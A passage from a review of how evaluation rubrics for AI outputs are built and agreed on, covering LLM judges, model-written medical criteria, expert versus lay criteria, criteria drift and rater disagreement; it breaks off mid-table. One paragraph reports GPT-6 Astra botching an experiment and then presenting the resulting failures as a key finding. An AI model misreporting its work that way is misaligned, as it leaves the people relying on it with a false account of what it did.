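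*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges gained a lot from debate. Most ways of combining several LLM judges did not significantly improve accuracy, and enlarging a panel from three judges to seven gave no reliable benefit. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, debate among Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude did about as well as a majority vote.

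*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026) had recipients judge AI feedback. For each of 44 meta-analyses in economics, an author ranked three AI reports on the paper by usefulness, without knowing which system had written which. Recipients preferred a report from a single pass by one model to reports from two debate tools, one of which used about thirty times as many tokens. The researchers who ran the study had built both debate tools and expected them to win.

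The evidence for giving a judge good criteria is stronger than the evidence for making judges debate. Chen and colleagues did not compare MAJ-EVAL with a cheaper alternative, a single judge that applies the extracted criteria as an ordinary rubric. If that judge did as well as the full panel, developers could use the criteria without the panel and save most of the cost.

### Rubrics that models write case by case

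A model can also write separate criteria for each conversation, as HealthBench's physicians did. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small medical model. For each new consultation, the system finds similar HealthBench conversations and the criteria physicians wrote for them. A language model uses these as examples to write new criteria, with positive and negative points as in HealthBench. An LLM judge scores the small model's replies against these criteria, and training rewards high-scoring replies.

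The system wrote 25,020 criteria for 2,082 consultations, about 12 for each. Training on them raised the small model's score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 7.0 to 27.5. With 28,000 consultations, the score reached 37.3.

A separate experiment tested how much the physicians' examples contributed. The model scored 7.22 before training, 10.69 after training on criteria written without the examples, and 17.89 after training on criteria written with them. Without the examples, nearly identical rubrics for different cases were also about 16 times as likely. These results are strong evidence that the method extends physicians' work instead of replacing it, and Wang, Liu and colleagues list their reliance on human-written examples as a limitation.

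The experiment may somewhat overstate the benefit. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the hardest conversations out of the examples, but the criteria for both sets of conversations came from HealthBench. A model trained on HealthBench-style criteria has an advantage on HealthBench, whether or not patients would find its advice better. The trained model's score for communication quality also fell from 57.5 to 42.1 in the largest training run, a loss that patients might notice more than the gains. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to safety constraints in the rubrics.

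A physician also reviewed 686 of the generated criteria, from 60 cases on which LLM judges had tended to disagree, and rated 90.7% of them clinically meaningful. That is a good result for difficult cases, but the other criteria, about 64, could have rewarded the wrong behavior in training. The figure also doesn't measure what the criteria left out.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysAssistBench, a benchmark that relies on people to check its criteria. The benchmark tests AI assistants that help a physician by looking up hospital records and questioning a simulated patient. A pipeline of language models turned real records into 324 sessions of four turns each, with a rubric for every turn. Eight trained annotators checked and corrected all 1,296 turns, including the rubrics. A board-certified physician and the annotators separately assessed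 whether the sessions were realistic and coherent.

Many of the criteria concern facts that an annotator can check against the record, such as whether the assistant reported the right laboratory value. Model-written criteria are probably safest here, because checking the record settles most disputes. Other criteria concern clinical interpretation, where a physician's opinion matters more, but Du and colleagues describe the physician's task as assessing the sessions, not correcting the rubrics. An LLM judge gave the same verdict as the annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 sampled rubric items. This suggests that the criteria were clear, but the judge and the annotators could also agree on how to apply a mistaken criterion.

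### Teachers' reactions to AI-drafted rubrics

Teachers may be willing to let a model draft a rubric if they can change it. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops for 25 middle- and high-school teachers in the summer of 2025. The teachers wrote a rubric by hand for a sample programming assignment, then generated another with a commercial tool, MagicSchool.ai, using state standards in their prompts. They used the AI rubric to grade sample work. The rubrics were for students' programs, not AI-generated content, but drafting criteria is much the same work.

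Most of the teachers rarely wrote rubrics from scratch, because it took too long and the middle levels of performance were hard to tell apart. They called the AI rubrics strong starting drafts that made vague criteria clearer. On a five-point agreement scale, they gave the rubrics an average of 4.1 for having levels that were easy to distinguish and 4.0 for fitting the assignment's goals, but only 3.5 for using language suited to the students' grade. They also complained of generic wording, criteria that did not match their priorities, and the amount of editing required.

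Riahi and colleagues measured what teachers thought of the rubrics but did not test whether the rubrics improved grading. Nine of the 25 teachers had never taught computer science, so some may have had trouble noticing what a programming rubric had left out. The teachers disagreed about who would benefit most. Some thought the tool suited experienced teachers, who could improve a draft that a novice might just copy, while others thought it would help teachers with limited knowledge of the subject.

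The tool's main weakness was that criteria were hard to add, remove or revise. Some teachers could not work out how to change the points without generating the whole rubric again. A teacher who has to start over to change a criterion may accept the model's version because it is less work, even if she would have written something different.

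## Whether the groups ask for different things

If teachers, students and language models all wrote the same criteria, a developer could ask whichever was cheapest, nearly always a model. GPT-4o's criteria required a braille notetaker to have a screen, which suggests that the groups' criteria differ, but that comparison covered only one model and a few kinds of object. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison by giving experts, lay users and five models the same tasks.

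### Experts, lay users and models on the same tasks

The tasks came from nutrition and algebra teaching. The experts were five registered dietitians, who averaged twelve years' experience, and five math teachers, who averaged eight. The ten lay users had received help from a dietitian or nutritionist, or from a tutor or teaching assistant. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

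Each subject had three scenarios, written as user messages. In nutrition, one person asked whether a sugary cereal suited someone watching their blood sugar, a woman with Crohn's disease asked what to eat, and a 230-pound man wanted a weight-loss diet. In algebra, one student wanted a hint on a half-solved equation, another wanted feedback on a wrong solution, and a third asked when to use the quadratic formula.

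For each scenario, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the message alone. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three AI-generated answers and adding or revising criteria. The models went through the same two stages. These examples show how the results differed:

| Scenario | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommends cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar in detail |
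| Weight loss | Leaves out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
| Algebra hint | Offers another approach, such as finding a common denominator | Goes through the solution from the start and shows where the student is | Guides the student without solving the whole problem |
| Quadratic formula | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Opens with a short introduction to quadratic equations | States the formula correctly |

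The experts' criteria were the most specific. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a diet is "unsustainable", but not about whether an answer recommends a ketogenic one. The model's criterion for the hint mostly repeats the student's request for hints without the answer. Lay users wanted simple language, clear layout and food they could afford.

A specific criterion can still be wrong. One dietitian wanted the woman with Crohn's disease to drink an ounce of fluid a day for every two pounds she weighed. A judge could easily apply this rule, but Szymanski and colleagues do not report checking the experts' numbers against clinical guidelines.

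They also counted the criteria under each theme. For some of the themes, the table gives the average number per person or model, first for criteria written before reading the answers and then for criteria added or revised afterwards. People had no need to write the same criterion twice, so a lower second number does not mean that they abandoned a theme.

| Theme | Experts (before / after) | Lay users (before / after) | Models (before / after) |
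|---|---|---|---|
| **Nutrition:** dietary information | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 6.4 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Personalization | 2.2 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 1.2 |
| Understandable output | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| **Algebra:** reasoning and justification | 5.6 / 4.6 | 5.6 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 4.2 |
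| Correct math concepts | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 | 4.2 / 2.2 |
| Hinting strategy | 0.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 1.6 | 2.0 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 0 / 0.8 |

The groups differ most clearly on follow-up questions. Dietitians, much like the health practitioners Degachi and colleagues interviewed, wanted the system to ask about a person's past diets, state of mind and preferences before advising. No model wrote such a criterion at either stage, and lay users wrote hardly any. A developer who relied on models or lay users would probably have built a rubric that gave no credit for asking these questions.

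Other differences are smaller than the examples suggest. All three groups wrote about the same number of criteria on reasoning in algebra, and the models wrote criteria requiring personalized diet advice slightly more often than the dietitians did. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users cared more than the other groups about whether an answer was understandable. What the lay users wrote fits this conclusion, but some of the counts do not. In nutrition, the dietitians wrote more criteria on this theme in total than the lay users did, and the dietitians wrote all of theirs after reading the answers.

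Each group also had only five people, so one person could noticeably change its average. An average of 0.4 means two criteria across the group, and both could have come from the same person.

### When two criteria conflict

A developer could resolve most of these differences by combining the lists, but a few criteria contradict each other. The student who wanted a hint was solving (3x − 2)/4 + 5 = 7/2. She had subtracted 5 from both sides and did not know what to do with the fractions. After reading the answers, one teacher wrote that a response should stop at step one, because the student did not need the other steps yet. GPT-4o, however, added a criterion that the response should break down the next steps.

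The hint "Write 5 as 10/2, then subtract it from 7/2" meets the teacher's criterion but not GPT-4o's. Adding an explanation of how to remove the 4, then the 2, then the 3 would meet GPT-4o's criterion, but the hint would then fail the teacher's. The teacher's view seems common in the profession, since 20 of the 55 teachers with rubrics from the Stanford summit also wanted AI to leave students some of the hard thinking.

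In nutrition, a criterion from Claude 3.5 Sonnet required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian wanted the term left out, perhaps because a client would find it confusing.

Members of the same group also sometimes disagree. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike GPT-4o, produced a criterion calling for a hint that did not solve the whole problem. One lay user wanted the student to finish the equation alone, while another wanted a walk-through from the beginning. The teachers disagreed about the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real solutions an equation has. One wanted answers to cover its implications, and another wanted them not to describe what it does. So a developer who knows only that a criterion came from "teachers" cannot tell whether most teachers would accept it.

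### Why criteria change during grading

The second stage of the study tested for criteria drift. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after they noticed the problem while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs.

EvalGen has GPT-4 suggest pass-or-fail criteria based on the developer's prompt, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. While this runs, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

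Nine people who built software with language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. Their starting task was to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs for 100 tweets. The model was meant to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each tweet and describe each one in a sentence. Seven participants began with criteria, mostly ones the tool had suggested, and two began by grading five to ten outputs.

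As they graded, participants reinterpreted some criteria and added others. Those who had started by grading kept refining their criteria as they graded more outputs, and some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One said grading had revealed rules missing from the prompt. Another, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Suppose a teacher decides that a hint must state the next step. She passes "Subtract 5 from both sides" and rejects "What could you undo first to leave 3x by itself?" A few hints later, she realizes that she likes such questions and changes the criterion to allow them. Then she reads "What do you think you should do?", which wouldn't help a stuck student,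 and adds that a question must point to something in the equation.

She needed a criterion to grade the first hint, but she could write the final version only after grading several. Her early marks are now out of date. An LLM judge adjusted to match all her marks would be fitted to three different standards, so she would have to regrade the early hints before using them to test a judge.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that no one can determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine developers who had less than an hour for a task the researchers gave them. The developers had little reason to hold firm views on how to describe a person named in a tweet, whereas a dietitian has probably had a view on added sugar for years.

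Revising the criteria did not reliably produce checks that participants trusted, either. They rated how well the final checks matched their marks on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8.

*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) found similar difficulties with another tool, EvaluLLM. Its users describe what they want in their own words, and an LLM judge compares outputs from different models in pairs. Users can also choose the best outputs themselves, without seeing which model wrote them, to check how often the judge agrees with them.

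Eight data scientists and engineers at a large technology company used EvaluLLM to decide which model wrote the best news headlines. One struggled because he had to define his criteria before seeing any headlines. Another said it was hard, even in one's own mind, "to figure out what it means for a title to be good". Participants tended to start with accuracy and think about style later, and they wanted several rounds of revision.

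They also wanted the tool to show immediately how much the judge agreed with them and to suggest changes to their criteria. Both features would make revision faster. But if the suggestions aim only to increase agreement, users could adopt the judge's standard instead of correcting the judge.

### Learning from outputs or anchoring on them

Szymanski and colleagues also observed drift, but they question whether all of it was an improvement. Every group kept adding criteria after reading the answers, and many of the new criteria described things the answers already did well.

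After reading an answer that opened by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian asked for the verdict to come "right away". Other dietitians and teachers, who had not written about layout before, now wanted features such as bulleted lists. Some also asked for encouragement after reading answers with a friendly tone.

One explanation is that they were learning, since people often recognize a good feature they would never have thought to ask for. The other is that they were anchoring, treating the first examples they saw as the standard. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to belief updating, in which people revise their views in response to new information, and those who see the same information tend to move in the same direction.

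Anchoring can penalize other good answers. After reading the algebra answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the criterion that a response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step. The answers had used this step, and it is sensible. But a student could just as well work out 7/2 − 5 first, and a hint suggesting that would fail this criterion. One of the teachers had asked for alternative approaches.

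Many of the experts' new criteria are easier to explain as learning, because they corrected the answers instead of copying them. One dietitian read an answer recommending diets she considered potentially harmful, and added that responses should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Another saw "likely high" in an answer and wrote that an answer should say "high" whenever added sugar exceeds 20% of the daily value. These criteria still depended on which answers the dietitians read, but they applied knowledge that did not come from the answers.

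For layout and tone, the study cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone read the same three answers to each scenario. A better test would randomly assign one group of dietitians to read answers with bullet points and another to read equally good answers in paragraphs. If each group then asked for the format it had seen, that would be strong evidence of anchoring. A third group should spend the same 15 minutes thinking without reading any answers, since extra time alone may produce new criteria.

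The models seemed to anchor more than the people did. Szymanski and colleagues found that the models mostly described what was in the answers and did not add criteria for what was missing or wrong. However, the researchers asked people what they liked, disliked or would change, but prompted the models only to refine their criteria or create new ones. Three of the five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) had also generated the answers, so the sets they reviewed included their own.

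### Who should write criteria at which stage

Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow to get the benefits of all three groups while limiting anchoring:

- Experts write criteria from the task alone. If there is enough money, they return later to mark errors and omissions in the outputs, without giving quick overall scores.
- Lay users comment on outputs during the usability tests that developers would probably run anyway.
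- Models write basic checks that an output covers everything in the prompt, and help people turn vague criteria into precise ones. They do this without seeing any outputs.

The advice to consult experts first seems sound. Teachers often do the same when they write a marking rubric before reading students' work. Consulting experts first also records what they wanted before any model could influence them. A developer can then check whether each criterion added later corrects a fault in the model's output or copies a feature of it.

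The case for bringing in lay users only at the end is weaker. People who respond to finished outputs may talk mainly about what those outputs contain and miss a requirement that all of them ignore. Patients with arthritis raised fatigue when researchers asked about their illness in general, not when they reviewed a trial report. Lay users in this study also wrote many criteria before they had read anything. Talking with them at the start would take little time and might reveal a requirement that would otherwise be missed.

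Szymanski and colleagues suggest tools such as MetricMate, which prompts people to reflect on their criteria, for help with wording. They also warn against making every criterion precise, because some participants left a criterion broad on purpose to show where people would need to discuss the output. An LLM judge would still judge the output on such a criterion, and a developer might not notice that the discussion had never happened.

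Nobody has yet tested the workflow in practice, and the study behind it has limits beyond its size. The lay users in algebra all had university degrees and were remembering help they once received, whereas the scenarios were about high school students. Students who currently need help might ask for something else, so the results may reflect what educated adults want more than what recipients of a tutoring program want.

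The findings about models are the most likely to be out of date. All five models are now old, and they worked from a minimal prompt with no guidelines or expert examples. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting could produce different criteria. Physicians' examples made a large difference when a model wrote medical criteria for training, so a current model with access to dietary guidelines could plausibly write a sugar threshold. This would be easy to check, because the paper includes its scenarios and prompts.

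### Whether different criteria change the verdict

Different criteria matter in practice only if they lead to different decisions. Two rubrics that share little wording could still reject the same outputs. Szymanski and colleagues did not score any outputs with the criteria they collected.

Shankar and colleagues ran a test of this kind before their user study. They compared EvalGen, which used criteria people had chosen, with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria automatically. They used both systems to look for the bad outputs in two sets that two of the researchers had graded by hand.

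| | Product descriptions: people's criteria | Product descriptions: automatic criteria | Medical notes: people's criteria | Medical notes: automatic criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Bad outputs caught | 73% | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 39% | 39% | 10% | 10% |

The choice of criteria seemed to matter a great deal for product descriptions. Of the 49 bad descriptions, the four checks based on people's criteria caught about 36, while the nine automatic ones caught about 24. For the medical notes, which were information extracted from conversations between doctors and patients, the automatic system added a check for a neutral tone that the researchers had not asked for, but the overall results were the same.

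The comparison favored people's criteria because the same research team chose them and decided which outputs were bad. The two systems also implemented the criteria differently. To find descriptions that repeated bad reviews, one automatic check searched for phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge to decide whether the whole description was positive. Some of the gap on product descriptions may therefore come from better checks rather than better criteria.

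Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with its own criteria as an employer. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rubric that gave equal credit for a clear report and a valid experiment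 could have made this work look much better than it was.

Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees. Even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results failed, and a manager using only the index would have had no warning that they would.

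The criteria may not be the only reason a model can lead the index and still fail at the work, because the index and the work tasks also test different skills. Benchmarks can disagree for the same reason. In Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

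To isolate the effect of the criteria, an evaluator has to apply two rubrics to the same outputs. A company with a tutoring program could score 200 of its hints with a rubric from teachers and one from a model, then ask teachers and students to review the hints that got different verdicts. If the differences are few and minor, the cheaper rubric may be good enough for that program. If the model's rubric keeps passing hints that give away every step, the company will know what kind of bad hint it would miss without the teachers' rubric.

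## Whether members of one profession agree

Two teachers can disagree about what belongs in the rubric for AI-written hints, or about whether a particular hint meets a criterion they share. In the first case, one may want a hint to give only the next step while the other is happy with a full solution. In the second, both may want only the next step but disagree about "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15" because one thinks the student should do the subtraction herself. A developer who wants to score hints by "what teachers want" has to deal with both kinds of disagreement, since teachers who agree on a rubric may still score the same hint differently.

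### Choosing criteria by vote

The *Delphi method* brings a panel of experts toward agreement through repeated questionnaires. The experts answer separately and see one another's answers only anonymously, so a senior or confident colleague has less influence than in a focus group. Liao (2026) used it to develop criteria for AI that gives health consultations.

*A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy* describes a typical sequence. Round 1 produces a list of candidate statements. In round 2, the panelists rate their agreement with each one from 1 to 5 and can explain their ratings. The organizers keep a statement if at least 80% of the panel choose 4 or 5, and discard it if fewer than 60% do. Anything in between goes back to the panel with the group's anonymous feedback, for up to five rounds in all. With 20 math teachers, this might produce the following:

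| Proposed criterion | Agree in round 2 | Agree in round 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no mathematical error | 20 (100%) | Not needed | Kept |
| Gives only the next step | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) | Kept |
| Uses the student's name | 8 (40%) | Not needed | Discarded |

The result depends heavily on the threshold for consensus. *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing* reports that Delphi studies have set it anywhere from 51% to 100% agreement, and *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* cites a review of 100 studies in which the median threshold was 75%. The next-step criterion would have passed in round 2 with a threshold of 70%, but would still have failed after round 3 with one of 90%. Organizers should therefore choose the threshold before they see any votes.

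The percentages also don't show why people changed their minds. The three teachers who switched may have found their colleagues' reasons convincing, or they may just have noticed that they were in the minority.

Researchers often summarize such votes with measures of *content validity*, which is how well the items in a rubric represent the thing it is supposed to measure. The *item-level content validity index* is the share of experts who rate an item relevant, usually by choosing 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. *Lawshe's content validity ratio* uses the number who call the item essential, where N is the number of experts:

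ratio = (number calling it essential − N/2) / (N/2)

If 8 of 10 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. It is 1 if all of them call it essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. Neither measure can reveal a missing criterion, and the two can differ a lot for the same item. If all ten experts think a friendly tone is relevant but only five think it essential, the index is 1 and the ratio is 0.

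### One vote short in intensive care

In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) used both measures to build a rubric for AI that advises intensive care staff. A group at National Taiwan University Hospital based the first draft on existing tools for judging health information. After a symposium in Taiwan, a panel of 58 people from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft. The panel included 34 intensive care physicians, along with nurses, pharmacists and computer scientists.

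In December 2025, 42 of the panelists voted on six dimensions (integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness) and on 24 more specific items. To stay in, an item needed at least 70% of voters (30 of the 42) to call it necessary and a relevance index of at least 0.80. All six dimensions and 21 of the 24 items passed. The table compares the only unanimous item with the three that failed. Its vote counts and ratios were calculated from the published percentages.

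| Item | Called necessary | Content validity ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of content | 42 (100%) | 1.00 | Kept |
| Next-step planning | 29 (69.0%) | 0.38 | Dropped |
| Mechanistic understanding | 28 (66.7%) | 0.33 | Dropped |
| Alternative options | 27 (64.3%) | 0.29 | Dropped |

Next-step planning failed by one vote. The music therapy protocol's rules would have sent all three items back to the panel, but Yeh and colleagues held only one round of voting. They explain that the items were refined in earlier discussions and that they had few resources for more rounds.

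The steering committee also justified the cuts by saying that the three items overlapped with others. This is less convincing for some items, such as the one on alternative options. The committee considered it partly covered by an item on benefits and harms, but an answer could carefully weigh the benefits and harms of one drug without mentioning another.

The composition of the panel matters too. Of the 42 voters, 25 were from Taiwan, and eight sat on the steering committee that oversaw the framework. When Yeh and colleagues recalculated the results without those eight, the same 21 items passed the vote on necessity, but two fell just short on relevance, at 0.79. No patients took part, because the framework is for content that clinicians read. Patient-centered care was among the least supported of the items that were kept.

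### Agreeing on a rubric but not on the scores

Experts can approve a rubric and still use it differently. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (October 2026) presented a rubric for AI-generated health content in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. They based the first draft on 69 publications, and 23 experts revised it by email over three rounds. The rubric's ten dimensions are accuracy, safety, recognizing uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coercion.

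Fifteen clinicians then tried it on 250 outputs. These were answers to health questions from Reddit (including 50 replies by users tagged as physicians), images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters from oncologists to family doctors. Three or four clinicians rated each output on every dimension. They could strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree that the output met the standard, or choose "not applicable".

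In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, two clinicians gave the same answer only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of content. Merging the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options raised the range to 59.3%–79.6%. Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. This measure corrects for chance agreement, gives partial credit for near misses, and is less affected by lopsided ratings than kappa.

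Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement was about how good or bad an output was, rather than whether it was good or bad. The results support this, but in the worst case about four in ten pairs of ratings still did not match after the rating categories were merged.

Some of those mismatches may have involved the "not applicable" option, which clinicians chose for more than 30% of the referencing ratings on the Reddit questions. If one clinician marks a reply down for citing nothing and another decides that referencing does not apply, they disagree about whether the criterion is relevant to that reply, even though both have accepted the rubric.

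All 15 clinicians said the definitions and examples were appropriate and that they would use the rubric again. But they were instructed to imagine an expert's ideal answer before scoring, and eight were only "somewhat confident" that they could. Clinicians who imagined different ideal answers could reasonably have given different scores.

The earlier agreement on the rubric may also have been weaker than it looked. The 23 experts were all investigators on the study, and the revision ended when none of them objected to going ahead. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that silence or deference can count as agreement under this rule.

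Detailed scoring instructions may help clinicians agree. Yeh and colleagues have since written five indicators with scoring anchors for each IMPACT item, and report that eight clinicians who used them reached an *intraclass correlation* of 0.84. This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than between raters. The figure may describe the average of all eight clinicians' scores, which is more reliable than one clinician's score. In that case, the equivalent for a single clinician would be about 0.39.

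### Why physicians give different verdicts

HealthBench provides a much larger test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 shared criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, so this disagreement rate is equivalent to a kappa of only about 0.36.

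Differences in physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh graders. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement, and medical specialty also made little difference.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain but nothing was missing, the rate was about the same, at 13.4%. This suggests that a developer could prevent some disputes by saying more about the patient, but not most of them, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

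Much of the rest could be inconsistency within each physician. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis both times in only 53% of cases.

Psychiatrists differed much more consistently in a smaller study. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports on three psychiatrists who practiced together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor.

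The experts agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

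Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict between clinical philosophies that better measurement cannot remove. They are probably right that the two psychiatrists want different things. But a rubric could separate "reminds the user that it is an AI" from "suggests professional help". Both psychiatrists could then agree on whether a response met each criterion, and the only remaining dispute would be whether to require the reminder. That dispute would be easier to see and settle than a gap between scores of 4 and 2.

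The study also cannot show how common each philosophy is. It had only three raters, and the researchers chose them partly because their approaches differed. People who explain their scores afterwards may also make the scores sound more principled than they were.

The HealthBench results do not rule out such differences, because a physician who is strict about one criterion and lenient about another can look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians' strictness to vary by criterion, this accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variation that they had first attributed to the criteria themselves.

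The same experts may also agree well on one quality and badly on another, which a single figure for a profession's agreement would hide. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models on three qualities, with kappas of 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse".

### How teams negotiate criteria

Most tools for building LLM judges are designed for one person to write the criteria. *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, four in industry and six in universities. Developers often consulted domain experts only after the system worked reasonably well. One person or role usually had the final say, and this affected which criteria were kept. One participant said that a team "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Experts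 wanted to consult colleagues, but some wanted time to think alone first.

Chiang and colleagues then built MultEval, a website where a team can write criteria together. It is based on a theory of consensus that distinguishes five sources of disagreement. Applied to the criterion "the hint gives only the next step", they might look like this:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Two teachers define "step" differently |
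| Mental model | They expect the LLM judge to treat a question differently |
| Information | Only one knows that the class hasn't learned to divide both sides |
| Goals | One wants independent work, the other wants finished homework |
| Taste | Both want independence and speed, but rank them differently |

The distinction is useful because a definition could settle the dispute about "step", but not whether finishing the homework matters more than doing it alone.

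In MultEval, a user tries out a new wording for a criterion in a private workspace and sees which outputs pass or fail under it. She then submits the change as a proposal, with her reasons and any examples that show its effect. Colleagues can comment, vote or propose another version, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The system keeps a history of each criterion, including the role of everyone who changed it, so a newcomer can find out why it is worded as it is. It also shows dissimilar outputs first, since nearly identical ones are unlikely to expose a disagreement.

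A language model suggests which of the five sources lies behind each proposal, but even people find this hard. Two researchers who separately labeled 40 invented proposals agreed moderately on two of the sources, meaning and goals, and hardly better than chance on the other three. Chiang and colleagues therefore treat the label as a way to start a discussion.

Four teaching experts from one university had 30 minutes to write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors, using MultEval. They spent about ten minutes comparing the lists they had written individually and agreeing on vocabulary. After that, the administrator accepted proposals without reviewing them, because the discussion had removed the duplicates. One member estimated that the group had produced seven criteria and that one person would have produced two or three.

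The experts found it harder to decide how specific to be, and could not tell whether changes in wording would affect the LLM judge. They were also reluctant to put anyone in charge, but eventually chose an administrator. The administrator saw the job as keeping things organized, while some of the others expected the administrator to make the final decisions.

The four participants had few disagreements, so the case study provides little evidence on whether MultEval can resolve serious ones. They had worked together before, shared a professional background and could talk over Zoom, and they did not use several of MultEval's features. Chiang and colleagues call it a best case. Its clearest lesson may be that team members should write their lists separately and agree on terms before they start editing criteria.

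### Ways of handling what remains

No procedure will remove all disagreement, and an evaluator still has to produce a score. One option is to drop contested criteria, as Yeh and colleagues did and as Johnson and colleagues did with the red tape on canes, so that everything left in the rubric has broad support. But dropping a criterion can favor one side. For example, 60% of teachers might want hints to give only the next step. If the developer leaves this out for lack of consensus, the rubric won't penalize full solutions, which is what the other 40% wanted.

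Another option is to follow the majority. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, 41 physicians and pharmacists rated answers from a medical AI service, and the researchers resolved conflicting scores by using the most common one and a modified Delphi process. A majority gives a clear verdict, but it can produce odd results when an output must meet several criteria. Suppose three clinicians check whether a summary names a drug's main risk and says when to seek help, and it must do both to pass:

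| | Names the risk | Says when to seek help | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clinician 2 | Yes | No | No |
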